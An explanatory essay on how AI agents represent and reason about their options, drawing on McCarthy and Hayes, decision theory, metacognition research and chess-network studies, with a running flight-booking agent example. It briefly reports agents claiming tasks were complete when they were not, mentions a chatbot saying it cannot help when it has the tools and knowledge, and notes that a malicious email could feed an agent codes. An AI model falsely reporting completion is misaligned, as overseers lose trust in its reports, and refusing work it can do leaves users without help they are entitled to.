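# How AI agents represent and reason about the actions open to them

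## AI agents, their actions and metacognition

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a chessboard, a road, or a web browser logged in to someone's email. An action is anything the system can do that changes the environment or brings back information about it. Chess programs and self-driving cars are agents, but most current discussion of agents is about large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) combined with software that carries out what the models write. Such an agent can book a flight or repair a program well without representing what else it could have done. Long before language models existed, computer scientists were asking what it would take for a machine to know its own choices. Psychologists have studied a related capacity in people called metacognition, the ability to keep track of one's own thinking.

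Definitions of an agent differ in how much they require. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict one, in which agents act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt how they act. The last condition is awkward to apply to language models because their parameters usually stay fixed after training, so any adapting within a task has to come from the growing text they take as input. A looser definition, in which an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, is enough for asking what a system knows about its actions. It includes a chess program that never learns.

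An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, researchers write the policy as π, a function from states of the environment to actions. The environment has two other functions. One gives the next state after the agent acts, and the other gives a reward, a number for how good that state is. Learning means adjusting π to collect as much reward as possible. This scheme does not require the agent to represent the actions it does not take. For example, a policy can be a table that lists, for each state, only the action the agent will perform.

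### How a language-model agent acts

A language model on its own maps text to text and keeps no memory between uses. Developers turn it into an agent by adding what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, which is ordinary program code that assembles the model's input, runs external software for it, keeps records, and calls the model again.

The outside software consists of tools, and the developer writes a list entry for each one. *Tool use (function calling)*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a sample entry for a weather tool. The entry has a name, a one-sentence description, and a schema specifying that the tool takes one required input, the city and state as text.

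Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the tool list along with the user's message. The model replies with an ordinary answer or with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool, supplies values for its inputs, and carries an identifier. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the identifier is used to match the result to the request. The application runs the operation because, in Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the result added at the end, and the model writes its next reply. The loop usually ends when a reply contains no tool call.

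The model also never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and whatever the tool returns. It learns what a tool can and cannot do from a short description, earlier results, and training. For some common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with one exact schema, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. An agent's skill with a tool may therefore depend more on practice than on what it works out from the tool's description.

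An agent that books business travel might have four tools. The search tool finds flights and hotel rooms with their prices, the calendar tool reads the traveller's diary and adds entries to it, the payment tool charges a company card, and the messaging tool sends emails and returns the replies. A traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros, in time for Thursday's meeting. The model writes a calendar call, and the result shows that the meeting starts at 2 p.m. It then writes a search call, which returns two flights: one on Thursday morning for 340 euros, and one on Wednesday evening for 210 euros, which would mean a night in a hotel.

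At this point the agent could pay for either flight, message the traveller to ask whether the budget is firm, search again from another airport, or reply that nothing suitable exists. Each of these is an option, meaning an action available to the agent in its situation, and together they form its option set. The option set differs from the list of four tools because one tool yields many actions depending on its inputs, and a plain reply needs no tool. Suppose the model writes a payment call for the Wednesday flight. The software charges the card and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the traveller that the trip is booked. The policy here is the model and harness together, which take in the conversation so far and produce the next tool call or reply.

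### Monitoring and control

The booking agent can make mistakes about its own reasoning as well as about flights. For example, if there were two meetings in Lisbon that month, the agent might guess which one the traveller meant. A careful human assistant would notice the guess and check before paying. Noticing and checking are the two parts of metacognition. According to Proust's *Metacognition* (2025), the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage".

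The standard account of metacognition's two halves, monitoring and control, comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information about the object-level's state flows up to the meta-level. In control, information flows down from the meta-level to start, continue or stop what the object-level is doing. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Exchanging information does not by itself make one system "meta" to another, as when two department chairmen discuss each other's departments.

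Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. The booking agent would be monitoring itself without control if it wrote that it was unsure of the date and then paid anyway. A harness that stops the agent after twenty tool calls, whatever progress it has made, exercises control without monitoring.

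Even when an agent has both monitoring and control, its control is only as good as its monitoring. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied items at their own pace and were told to stay with each one until they were certain they would recall it. On the test, they recalled 49 per cent. This suggests that the students did stop when they felt ready, but that the feeling was a poor guide. An AI agent that stops checking once it is "confident" can fail in the same way.

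Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge monitoring requires. Some, whom Proust calls monists, hold that uncertainty counts as metacognitive only if the creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. Dualists think feelings of uncertainty can be metacognitive without any such judgement. They cite evidence that 20-month-old children, who do not yet talk about their mental states, turn to a caregiver for help selectively, when they cannot remember where a toy is. On the monist view, a neural network in which some internal signal of uncertainty triggers a second search would lack metacognition unless it also represented itself as uncertain. Dualists would not necessarily attribute metacognition to the network either, because they take feelings of uncertainty to be conscious experiences.

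Papers on language models use the word "metacognition" much more loosely. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition. Authors often use the term for a model reviewing and revising its output, which the survey notes fits the psychological concept only loosely. Others mean a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, or its internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The survey includes all these uses to cover the literature. That is reasonable for a survey, but it makes "metacognition" a weak guide to what any particular experiment measured.

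Van Duijn and colleagues offer a better guide by asking three questions about each finding: what exactly does the system monitor, how do we know, and does it use the result to control what it does next? Suppose a developer instructs the booking agent to review its answer, and the second draft is better. The improvement alone doesn't show that the agent monitored its work, because a second attempt may be better even if the agent never assessed the first. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that the evidence for control in language models is weaker than the evidence for monitoring. They also cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, which they interpret as a failure of self-monitoring.

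Developers can compensate by building checks into the harness, such as a rule that compares every booking with the calendar before payment. Whether the agent then has metacognition depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judging it by what it accomplishes rather than how. They acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is the right approach for someone deciding whether to trust the booking agent with a company card, but a check in the harness is not evidence of what the model itself represents.

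Burnell and colleagues add a third component to monitoring and control, metacognitive knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's own abilities and limitations. This knowledge is relevant to an agent's options because what the agent can get done depends both on its surroundings, such as whether a payment tool exists, and on its own cognition, such as whether it can reliably read a fare table.

### Having choices and being conscious of them

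In an essay on free will in robots, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) distinguished having choices from being conscious of them. An agent's choices are the results it can achieve in its situation. In the most important case, they depend on the agent's place in the causal order and not on how it works inside, and McCarthy defines "can" formally to reflect this. Consciousness of choices is the agent's knowledge of what it can achieve, which does depend on how the agent works inside because some part of its state has to express that knowledge. "Conscious" here does not imply feelings or inner experience.

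McCarthy's motto for the minimum requirement was "I can, but I won't", which he credited to his daughter Sarah at the age of four. He thought rather simple programs could represent this much. An agent can also know that it can do something before it knows how. McCarthy would know that he could give checkmate in three moves in a newspaper chess problem because the column said so, even before he had found the moves.

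McCarthy's main example of the gap was the chess program. A typical program generates the legal moves, scores each one and plays the highest. It considers the moves one at a time and compares only their scores. Human players also consider the set of moves as a whole. They call a position cramped when it offers few moves that are not disastrous, and they try to cramp an opponent even when they see no other advantage in it. McCarthy guessed that a program as strong as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, but using a millionth of the computation, would need to reason about its moves in this way too. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he allowed that chess programs have a basic kind of free will because they compare consequences, but denied that they are conscious of having it.

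An agent can have choices it doesn't know about, as the booking agent shows. If it had been trained on thousands of bookings in which payment directly followed search, it might pay for the cheaper of the two Lisbon flights at once. It could ask the traveller about Wednesday night first, since the messaging tool works, but nothing in its behaviour would suggest that it considered this. If a ten-line script that always buys the cheapest fare replaced the language model, with the four tools still connected, the agent would have the same choices by McCarthy's external standard, even though the script knows nothing of them.

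Conversely, an agent can represent an option that it does not have. If the card it uses to book flights is blocked, the payment tool is still on its list, so the model still treats paying as something it can do and may reason very well about which flight to pay for. Strictly, this is a false belief and not knowledge, but it is still an internal representation of the option.

A language-model agent's input includes a list of tools, which represents possible actions and which the model can usually recite when asked. This gives some reason to think that the agent, unlike the script, is aware of its choices. But a developer wrote the list before the Lisbon request arrived, and it contains tools, not the specific actions that make sense given the day and the two fares. Including the list in the input also doesn't guarantee that it affects the model's choice.

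### Four questions about an agent's options

An agent's options depend on facts about the world. An engineer could identify many of the booking agent's options by examining the tools, the card and the permissions, without any theory of the model's mind. Finding out whether the agent represents those options requires evidence about the model, some of which comes from its behaviour. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given fact from a network's internal activations, and they can alter those activations to see whether the agent's choice changes.

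An agent may represent an option and still be wrong about its limits. The booking agent has no tool for cancelling a ticket. If it pays for the Wednesday flight on the assumption that it can undo the purchase later, it is right that it can pay but wrong that it can cancel. Researchers can test this kind of knowledge by comparing what the agent expects to be able to do with what it then manages to do.

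Reasoning about the options as a set requires more than assessing each one. An agent could assess every fare accurately and never notice that all of them are non-refundable, so that any purchase leaves it with no way to respond if the meeting moves. McCarthy wanted robots to be able to conclude that their present possibilities are too few and take steps to have more of them in similar situations later. The booking agent could look for a flexible ticket at a slightly higher price or, before the next trip, ask the company for a way to cancel.

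## What makes an action available to an agent

A deterministic program in a given state will do exactly one thing. If a developer fixes the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its words, the booking agent will respond to the two Lisbon fares in the same way every time. Suppose it pays for the Wednesday flight. The program's state ruled out asking the traveller about the budget first, though it seems natural to say that the agent could have asked. If the agent really had both options, "could" must mean something that doesn't require the program to be unpredictable.

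### Cutting the output lines

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) proposed a meaning of "can" that applies to deterministic machines. They wanted to build a program that chooses by working out the results of the different things it can do. The program would have to conclude that it has alternatives, and this conclusion had to be true even though the program is deterministic.

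McCarthy and Hayes model the world as a set of simple machines, called finite automata, that exchange signals. Each automaton has a state, and its next state depends on its current state and the signals it receives. A person or a program is one automaton, and the surroundings are one or more others. To find out what an automaton p can do, McCarthy and Hayes imagine disconnecting its output lines and feeding in chosen signals instead. In a situation s, p can bring about a condition π, written can(p, π, s), if some sequence of these signals would eventually put the system into a state where π holds. This doesn't depend on the rules inside p that determine its actual output.

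Their example has three automata whose states are numbers, all starting at 0. Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at every step. It sends the signal 2 while its state is 0, and the signal 1 after that. Automaton 3 stays at 0 and sends 0. Automaton 2 adds up what it receives from both:

a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

a₂ is the state of automaton 2, and s₁ and s₃ are the signals from automata 1 and 3. The table gives the state of automaton 2 when the system runs normally and when someone substitutes a different signal at time 0.

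| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton 1 sends 1 at time 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Automaton 3 sends 1 at time 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In the normal run, automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2. Its state never decreases, so it is never in state 1. If automaton 1 had sent 1 at the start instead of 2, automaton 2 would have reached state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. Automaton 3 cannot do this, because automaton 1's signal adds 2 at the first step whatever automaton 3 sends.

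McCarthy and Hayes argue that this sense of "can" suits a program that decides by reasoning. Until it finishes, the program has not computed what it will do, so it can sensibly treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. (A program that can prove things about its own choice faces a further difficulty, the five-and-ten problem, in which it reaches absurd conclusions about the action it doesn't take.)

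Cutting the lines also prevents a kind of backward reasoning. In *The Mystery of Agency*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but this is no reason for him to hire it. If we cut the connection between Jack's finances and his choice and set the choice to "limousine", his finances stay the same except that he has spent £2,000.

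McCarthy and Hayes give two refined versions of the definition for agents that receive information from outside the system. The stricter version requires one fixed sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever information comes in. The looser version lets the outputs depend on the inputs, so an agent can achieve a goal if some automaton put in its place would achieve it. For example, the booking agent has to copy a flight's reference code from the search results into its payment call. No fixed sequence of calls would work for every code the search might return, but a program that read the code could succeed. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was better, and McCarthy later expected both to be useful. For an agent that calls tools in a loop, the looser version gives more sensible answers.

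### Where to make the cut

On either version, an agent's options depend only on its place in the system, so a clumsy person and an acrobat standing in the same spot would have the same options. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive. They make it less so by treating a person as several automata and drawing the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system further inside the person.

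With the cut at the joints, a person can do whatever some sequence of joint movements would achieve. This is a good test of whether someone can fit through a hole, but it also implies that people can jump over buildings, since some joint movements would do it. A cut where nerve signals enter the muscles accounts for the limits of muscle and rules out the jump. It still implies that anyone can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep anyone upright.

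McCarthy and Hayes also place the cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which contains the person's knowledge and tries to carry the decisions out. With the cut there, someone who doesn't know the President's secret telephone number cannot dial it. But if you read out the digits and asked whether the person could dial that particular number, the answer would be yes.

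The boundary of a language-model agent can also be drawn in several places. The outermost is the stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Suppose the airline takes 50 euros off the 340-euro morning flight for customers who have an eight-character discount code, and the booking agent has never seen the code. Some sequence of tokens makes a correct payment call with the right code. If the boundary is drawn here, then, the agent can book the flight for 290 euros, and it can also log in to any account that needs only a password.

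A developer could instead count only the requests that the harness accepts as tool calls because they match a tool's schema. This makes the list of actions much shorter but hardly changes what the agent can achieve, because a malformed request usually produces only an error message. The list still includes a payment call with the right discount code, since that call is valid.

The discounted flight is ruled out as an option only if the cut comes between the agent's plan and the process that turns plans into calls. A developer can approximate this cut by writing a plan into the model's text, such as "enter the discount code and pay for the morning flight", and letting the model continue. The model could only guess the code. It would probably succeed with a plan to ask the traveller about staying on Wednesday night, so asking is an option even in this narrow sense, whether or not the agent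 would have thought of it. The method is rough because the same network writes plans and carries them out, and it may not follow a plan that someone else wrote.

Some uses of "cannot" don't fit any of these distinctions. McCarthy and Hayes mention a person who cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings. A chatbot that answers "I can't help with that" when it has the necessary tools and knowledge uses the word in much the same way. Narrowing the meaning of "can" further would eventually leave an agent able to do only what it actually does, which would make the word superfluous.

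McCarthy and Hayes therefore don't look for a single best cut. A security team assessing what damage the booking agent could do should consider every valid call, since a malicious email might supply a code or password the agent lacks. The traveller cares more about what the agent can do with what it knows.

### The boundary between agent and surroundings

So far the world has been treated as already divided into an agent and its surroundings. McCarthy and Hayes raise this as an objection to their own account, and illustrate it with two Martians watching people in a room. One Martian treats each person as a unit, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The two divisions can give different answers about what each part can do.

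They reply that the ordinary division has weaker connections between its parts. A head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and after the meeting it keeps interacting with its body but not with the other heads.

McCarthy and Hayes use a counting argument to conclude that our division of the world into people and things is almost certainly unique and objective. We can write each possible state of a closed system into its own cell of a grid. Each arrangement describes the system as two interacting automata, one whose states are the rows and another whose states are the columns. Each automaton starts with as many signals as it has states, but signals that have the same effect on the receiver can count as one. A good arrangement leaves few distinct signals. Only a small fraction of systems have a good arrangement, so a system that has one is very unlikely to have a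 second that is really different. McCarthy and Hayes only sketch the count, and it supports their conclusion only if we can treat the real world like a random draw from all possible systems.

The argument is more convincing against the Martian who groups the heads together than against a boundary drawn a little further in or out. Suppose the booking agent's harness refuses any payment above 300 euros. If the agent is the model alone, it cannot buy the 340-euro ticket, because the harness will block the payment whatever the model writes. If the agent includes the harness, it can buy the ticket but won't, because the rule is now part of how it decides. Both boundaries are natural, and little besides text crosses either. Counting signals therefore doesn't settle which to use, and anyone listing an agent's options has to specify what the agent includes.

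Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat identifying the available actions as an unsolved step in describing a good decision. Calculating the expected value of every available action and taking the best requires knowing which actions are available. They ask which actions a deterministic procedure could have taken, given that it will select exactly one. They warn that identifying this set may not be easy, particularly when the line between agent and environment is blurry. They then set the problem aside and study how to evaluate actions once the set is known.

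In an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An engineer listing the system's possible actions in advance would probably not have included receiving radio.

Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a modern method similar to the 1969 cut. In one standard version of causal decision theory, the theorist draws a graph of causes and effects, disconnects the agent's action from its causes, and sets the action by hand. But an accurate description of a computer contains transistors, and no single item in it corresponds to "the action". A simplified graph may leave out something important, such as the fact that one choice takes more computation than another and might overheat the machine.

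A tool list cannot fully specify the actions available to a language-model agent if one of the tools runs shell commands. The agent can use that tool to write and run new programs, and no developer could list everything those programs might do. Experimenters who test whether agents notice missing tools can still rely on a tool list, because they decide which tools to supply.

### What belongs on an agent's own list

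Even a complete account of what an agent can do may be the wrong list for the agent to choose from. Philosophers have written little about this, as *Options as mentalia* (2026) points out, because theories of choice usually take a well-defined set of options as their starting point. The standard theory ranks options by expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) U(Oᵢ)

To calculate the expected utility of a statement A, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome, U(Oᵢ), by the probability of that outcome given A, and then adds up the results. This works for any statement, whether or not anyone can make it true. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the statement that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility even though nobody can choose it now.

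The problem remains even if the list includes only things the agent can do. Hedden imagines a hiker, Jane, at a fast creek with water up to mid-thigh. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. Fording the creek means getting across, so the probability that she fails to get across, given that she fords it, is zero. The formula therefore leaves out the risk that worries her and ranks fording above turning back. Hedden then adds a twin with the same beliefs and desires, at a creek she is unable to cross. If an agent's options were whatever she is able to do, the two women ought to do different things, even though neither could tell which of them she was.

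Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent is able to do and believes she is able to do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. An action such as fording a creek can't meet all these conditions, but Hedden argues that deciding to ford it can, and that an agent's options are therefore the decisions she is able to make. The expected utility of deciding to ford the creek accounts for the chance that she won't get across.

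The proposal suits tool calls quite well. Suppose two booking agents have identical text in their contexts, but one has a working card and the other has a card that the bank has blocked. Both can send a payment request, but only the first can pay. An agent that compares "pay for the flight" with "ask the traveller" repeats the mistake in the creek calculation. If it compares "send a payment request" with "ask the traveller" instead, it can allow for the request failing.

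Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects that even decisions depend on the outside world. In Koon's example, someone with savings can decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will interfere with the person's brain only if they are about to choose the woodchipper. That decision is therefore unavailable, although the person's mind is just as it would be without the angel. Hedden had responded to such cases by arguing that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone under this kind of control. Koon finds this implausible, because buying lottery tickets is still foolish when the person could invest.

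Koon's objection also works without angels. Any agent could have an exact mental duplicate who is about to be killed by a bus they haven't seen. The duplicate has no options, so if options depended only on the mind, no agent would ever have any. For the booking agent, the duplicate would be a copy with the same conversation, running on a server that is about to lose power.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) separates what an agent can do from how the agent should describe it when choosing. Someone who finds a bush that might bear blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries shouldn't treat "eat a blueberry" as an option, even if the berries are blueberries, because this description assumes they aren't poisonous. "Eat something" is too broad, because it doesn't distinguish eating a berry from eating a cracker in the person's bag.

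Being sure that one can do something is not enough either. Suppose a person knows that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. The person can be certain that one of the available choices amounts to eating the blueberry without knowing which choice that is. The same difficulty arises with the secret telephone number.

Schwarz considers a stricter test, on which something is an option only if the agent could become certain of doing it just by deciding to. This correctly rules out "eat the blueberry", but it also rules out nearly everything else, because muscles can fail and people can be unsure even of what they have decided. Schwarz also borrows a case from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and in effect chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" covers too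 many of these settings, and he doesn't know the exact joint angles that distinguish them, so Hedden's theory doesn't give him a usable list of options.

Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's options can be internal labels, X₁, X₂ and so on, each connected to a motor signal. The labels don't describe movements, so the robot has to learn what tends to follow from each. It might give X₁ an 80 per cent chance of moving it left and a 20 per cent chance of leaving it in place, then lower the first figure when it learns that the floor is slippery. The robot can be certain that it has chosen X₁ without being certain of any fact about the world. Schwarz sets aside cases in which something blocks the choice itself, so the solution doesn't answer Koon.

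An agent has to predict what a tool call will do. A tool name such as "pay_for_flight" describes a successful outcome, and a model that treats the name as a guarantee will leave out the possibility of failure when it compares actions.

Koon is right that an agent's options depend on the world, and Hedden is right that an agent can choose only using the information it has. These claims conflict only if an agent's options must match its own representation of them.

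### Possibilities at the level of agency

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) gives a different answer to the puzzle about determinism. When we explain an action by someone's beliefs and goals, we assume the person had several possible actions, evaluated them, and chose on that basis. Economists explain shoppers' purchases this way, and the explanation would make no sense if the shoppers had no alternatives. List argues that if we have good reasons to explain an AI system's behaviour in the same way, we also have good reasons to think it has alternatives.

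In List's view, an agent running on deterministic hardware can still have more than one possible action, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of the booking agent's computer that includes every binary operation allows only one next step. A description of the agent's goals and information, such as that its goal is to find a cheap flight and it has the two fares, fits a huge number of detailed states. In some of those states the agent goes on to pay, and in others it asks the traveller a question, so both actions are possible at this level.

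Having alternatives is one of List's three conditions for free will, along with goal-directed agency and control over one's actions. Frank Martela examined two language-model agents and found that they met all three, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

One problem is that vague descriptions leave almost everything open. "The coin is in the air" allows for both heads and tails, but the coin doesn't have options. List can answer that only the alternatives of agents matter here, and a coin is not an agent. But Schwarz discusses a puzzle that does apply to agents. If the laws of nature are deterministic, and we hold them and the past fixed, the only choice left is the one the agent makes. Describing the agent less precisely leaves out the details that settle its choice, but those details still settle it. List would say that they belong to a level at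 which it makes no sense to talk about choices. This is a reasonable account of how we use the word "possible", but it doesn't tell us which actions to include in a particular agent's option set.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects instead that List's conditions establish only functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention at the time. It argues that free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals. Even if this is right about free will and responsibility, an agent that can't revise its goals may still have alternative actions, because there may be several ways to pursue those goals.

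Simple programs are a harder case for List. A chess program compares legal moves, which sounds like choosing between alternatives. In a late 2024 version of the paper, List replied that we should credit a system with choice only if we cannot explain its behaviour otherwise. We can explain a chess program as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, so it doesn't qualify. In later versions, the general test is looser: we must have good explanatory reasons to regard the system as choosing.

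The stricter test has the odd consequence that the booking agent might cease to have alternatives if researchers worked out exactly how its network operates, even though nothing about the agent or its tools had changed. Under McCarthy and Hayes's definition, the chess program can make any legal move, regardless of what people can explain about it. Their definition also suggests an experiment in which an engineer replaces the booking agent's next output with a message to the traveller, lets the software send it, and sees whether a reply comes back.

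## Reacting to a situation and comparing alternatives

If the engineer's substituted message gets a reply, the booking agent could have asked the traveller before paying. But the agent may have gone straight from the two fares to a payment call without weighing asking against paying. McCarthy based his theory of free will on the difference between comparing alternatives and reacting directly to a situation. A system that reacts directly has no free will in his sense, however well it acts.

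### A deterministic theory of choice

McCarthy's theory of simple deterministic free will divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences. The second decides which action is preferable and does it. The whole mechanism is deterministic, but the first part uses a theory that does not determine which action will happen.

He wrote the theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Its main function, Result(e, s), gives the situation that follows if event e occurs in situation s. Many events could occur in s, and the function doesn't specify which one will, so it describes a branching set of futures. Two further formulas select a branch for an actor who can do either a₁ or a₂:

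Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)) then a₁ else a₂

In the first formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. In the second, Choose returns a₁ if the actor prefers the situation a₁ would lead to, and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who has two actions available in situation S₀ and always prefers to be richer:

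Result(A₁, S₀) = S₁, and Wealth(John, S₁) = $2 million

Result(A₂, S₀) = S₂, and Wealth(John, S₂) = $1 million

If Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, s′), then Prefers(John, s, s′)

It follows that John does A₁. He was always going to do A₁, but the derivation uses the result of A₂, an action he doesn't take. John differs in this respect from a machine with the rule "in S₀, do A₁", which would end up with the same two million dollars without representing A₂.

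The agent computes the situations in these formulas, and they leave out most of the world. John's situations contain only his wealth. The situation the booking agent computes for "pay for the Wednesday flight" might contain a ticket, a charge of 210 euros and a night in a hotel. McCarthy thought that part of the problem of building human-level AI was working out what these simplified situations should contain.

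He also wrote down a more general version, in which the actor prefers one action to another for reasons other than the situations they lead to. He doubted it was useful, because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except through their results.

The theory doesn't require an agent to know that it has choices, talk about them, or look more than one step ahead. Still, McCarthy thought that almost all animal behaviour and much human behaviour didn't qualify. Blinking to protect the eye involves no comparison of consequences, but deciding whether to push through bushes that might scratch the eye does. Practice can replace deliberate choice with an immediate response.

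### Lookup tables and the ape experiment

The usual program for tic-tac-toe considers its possible moves. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table. A program that used the table would play identically, but it wouldn't compare alternatives. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had already built such tables for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concluded that whether a system has simple deterministic free will depends on its structure, not just its behaviour.

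The obvious way to fill in the table is to compare moves in advance. The program that uses the table then only reacts. A neural network trained to copy a searching program's choices may also only react, but nobody can tell by looking at the finished network whether it contains something like a table or something like a search.

A table for all of chess would be impossibly large. McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs must therefore have at least simple deterministic free will. If he was right, good play in a complicated enough game is evidence about a program's structure.

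McCarthy's proposed experiment with apes uses the same idea. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, the ape might simply learn which way to push the lever for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested a sequence of six baffles with two settings each, giving 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape would practise on 32 of them and then face the other 32. If it succeeded without further trial and error, he thought one could reasonably conclude that the ape could predict the successive bounces.

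Memorising the first 32 combinations wouldn't help the ape with the rest, and guessing would win it about 16 prizes. But success would show only that the ape had learned something general, not necessarily how to follow the prize. For example, if the prize always struck the same baffle last, the ape could watch that baffle and ignore the other five.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did something similar with chess, using about 530 million practice positions instead of 32. They took the positions from 10 million online games. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion estimates. The team then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language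 models, to predict these estimates.

The trained network receives a chess position and one legal move, and predicts the chance of winning. A short program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The program does not explore the opponent's replies. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also fully solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. AlphaZero, an earlier engine from DeepMind, solved 95.6 per cent using search.

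The network's rating against other programs, however, was only 2299. In a winning position it often rated many moves as equally good, so it could switch between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the scores and choose among the moves, so the online games involved a little search.

Whether these results count against McCarthy's conjecture depends on how the program uses the network. Ruoss and colleagues compared three methods, using small networks with 9 million parameters.

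| Method | What the network receives | Move played | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | The position and one legal move | The one with the highest predicted chance of winning | 83.3% |
| State values | The position after one legal move | The one that leaves the opponent the lowest predicted chance | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | The current position only | The one with the highest probability in the output | 65.7% |

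The state-value method matches McCarthy's formulas almost exactly, with the rules of chess supplying Result and the network supplying Prefers. The action-value method, which the 270-million-parameter network uses, is closer to the general version he doubted, because it scores a move without constructing the resulting position. Both methods consider every legal move, and McCarthy never required an agent to look beyond the first step, so a program can compare alternatives in his sense without search.

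Behavioural cloning is a better counterexample because it maps the position straight to a move. It did worst, but Ruoss and colleagues attributed most of the action-value method's advantage to having nearly thirty times as many training examples, and a comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported this. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is a much stronger example. It normally searches, but its policy network takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, this network scored 2292 in a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, about the same as their largest transformer (2299).

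So a program can play excellent chess without any explicit step that lists moves and compares their results. McCarthy's conjecture can still be true only if training has built such a comparison into the network itself. Deeper networks did better, which hints that it has. With the same number of parameters, networks with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles and networks with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent. Extra layers would help a network that works through a line of play step by step, but they also help with many other things, and networks with 4 layers did worse than those with 2.

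### Probes and interventions

McCarthy assumed that frogs react to flies without considering consequences, but he described internal evidence that would convince him that a frog was comparing them. An area of the frog's brain would respond differently to different kinds of fly in its mouth, and would respond the same way, perhaps more weakly, when the frog only saw that kind of fly. A frog looking at two flies would show first one response and then the other, and would choose consistently according to taste. Such evidence is much easier to look for in an artificial network, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them.

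A probe does the recording half of this work. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save its activations, and label each set with the fact they are interested in, such as the move that the network makes two turns later. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

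If a probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. But the probe might have learned to compute the answer from details of the input still present in the activations. Researchers check for this by training other probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights. A more serious limitation is that the network may not use the information. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

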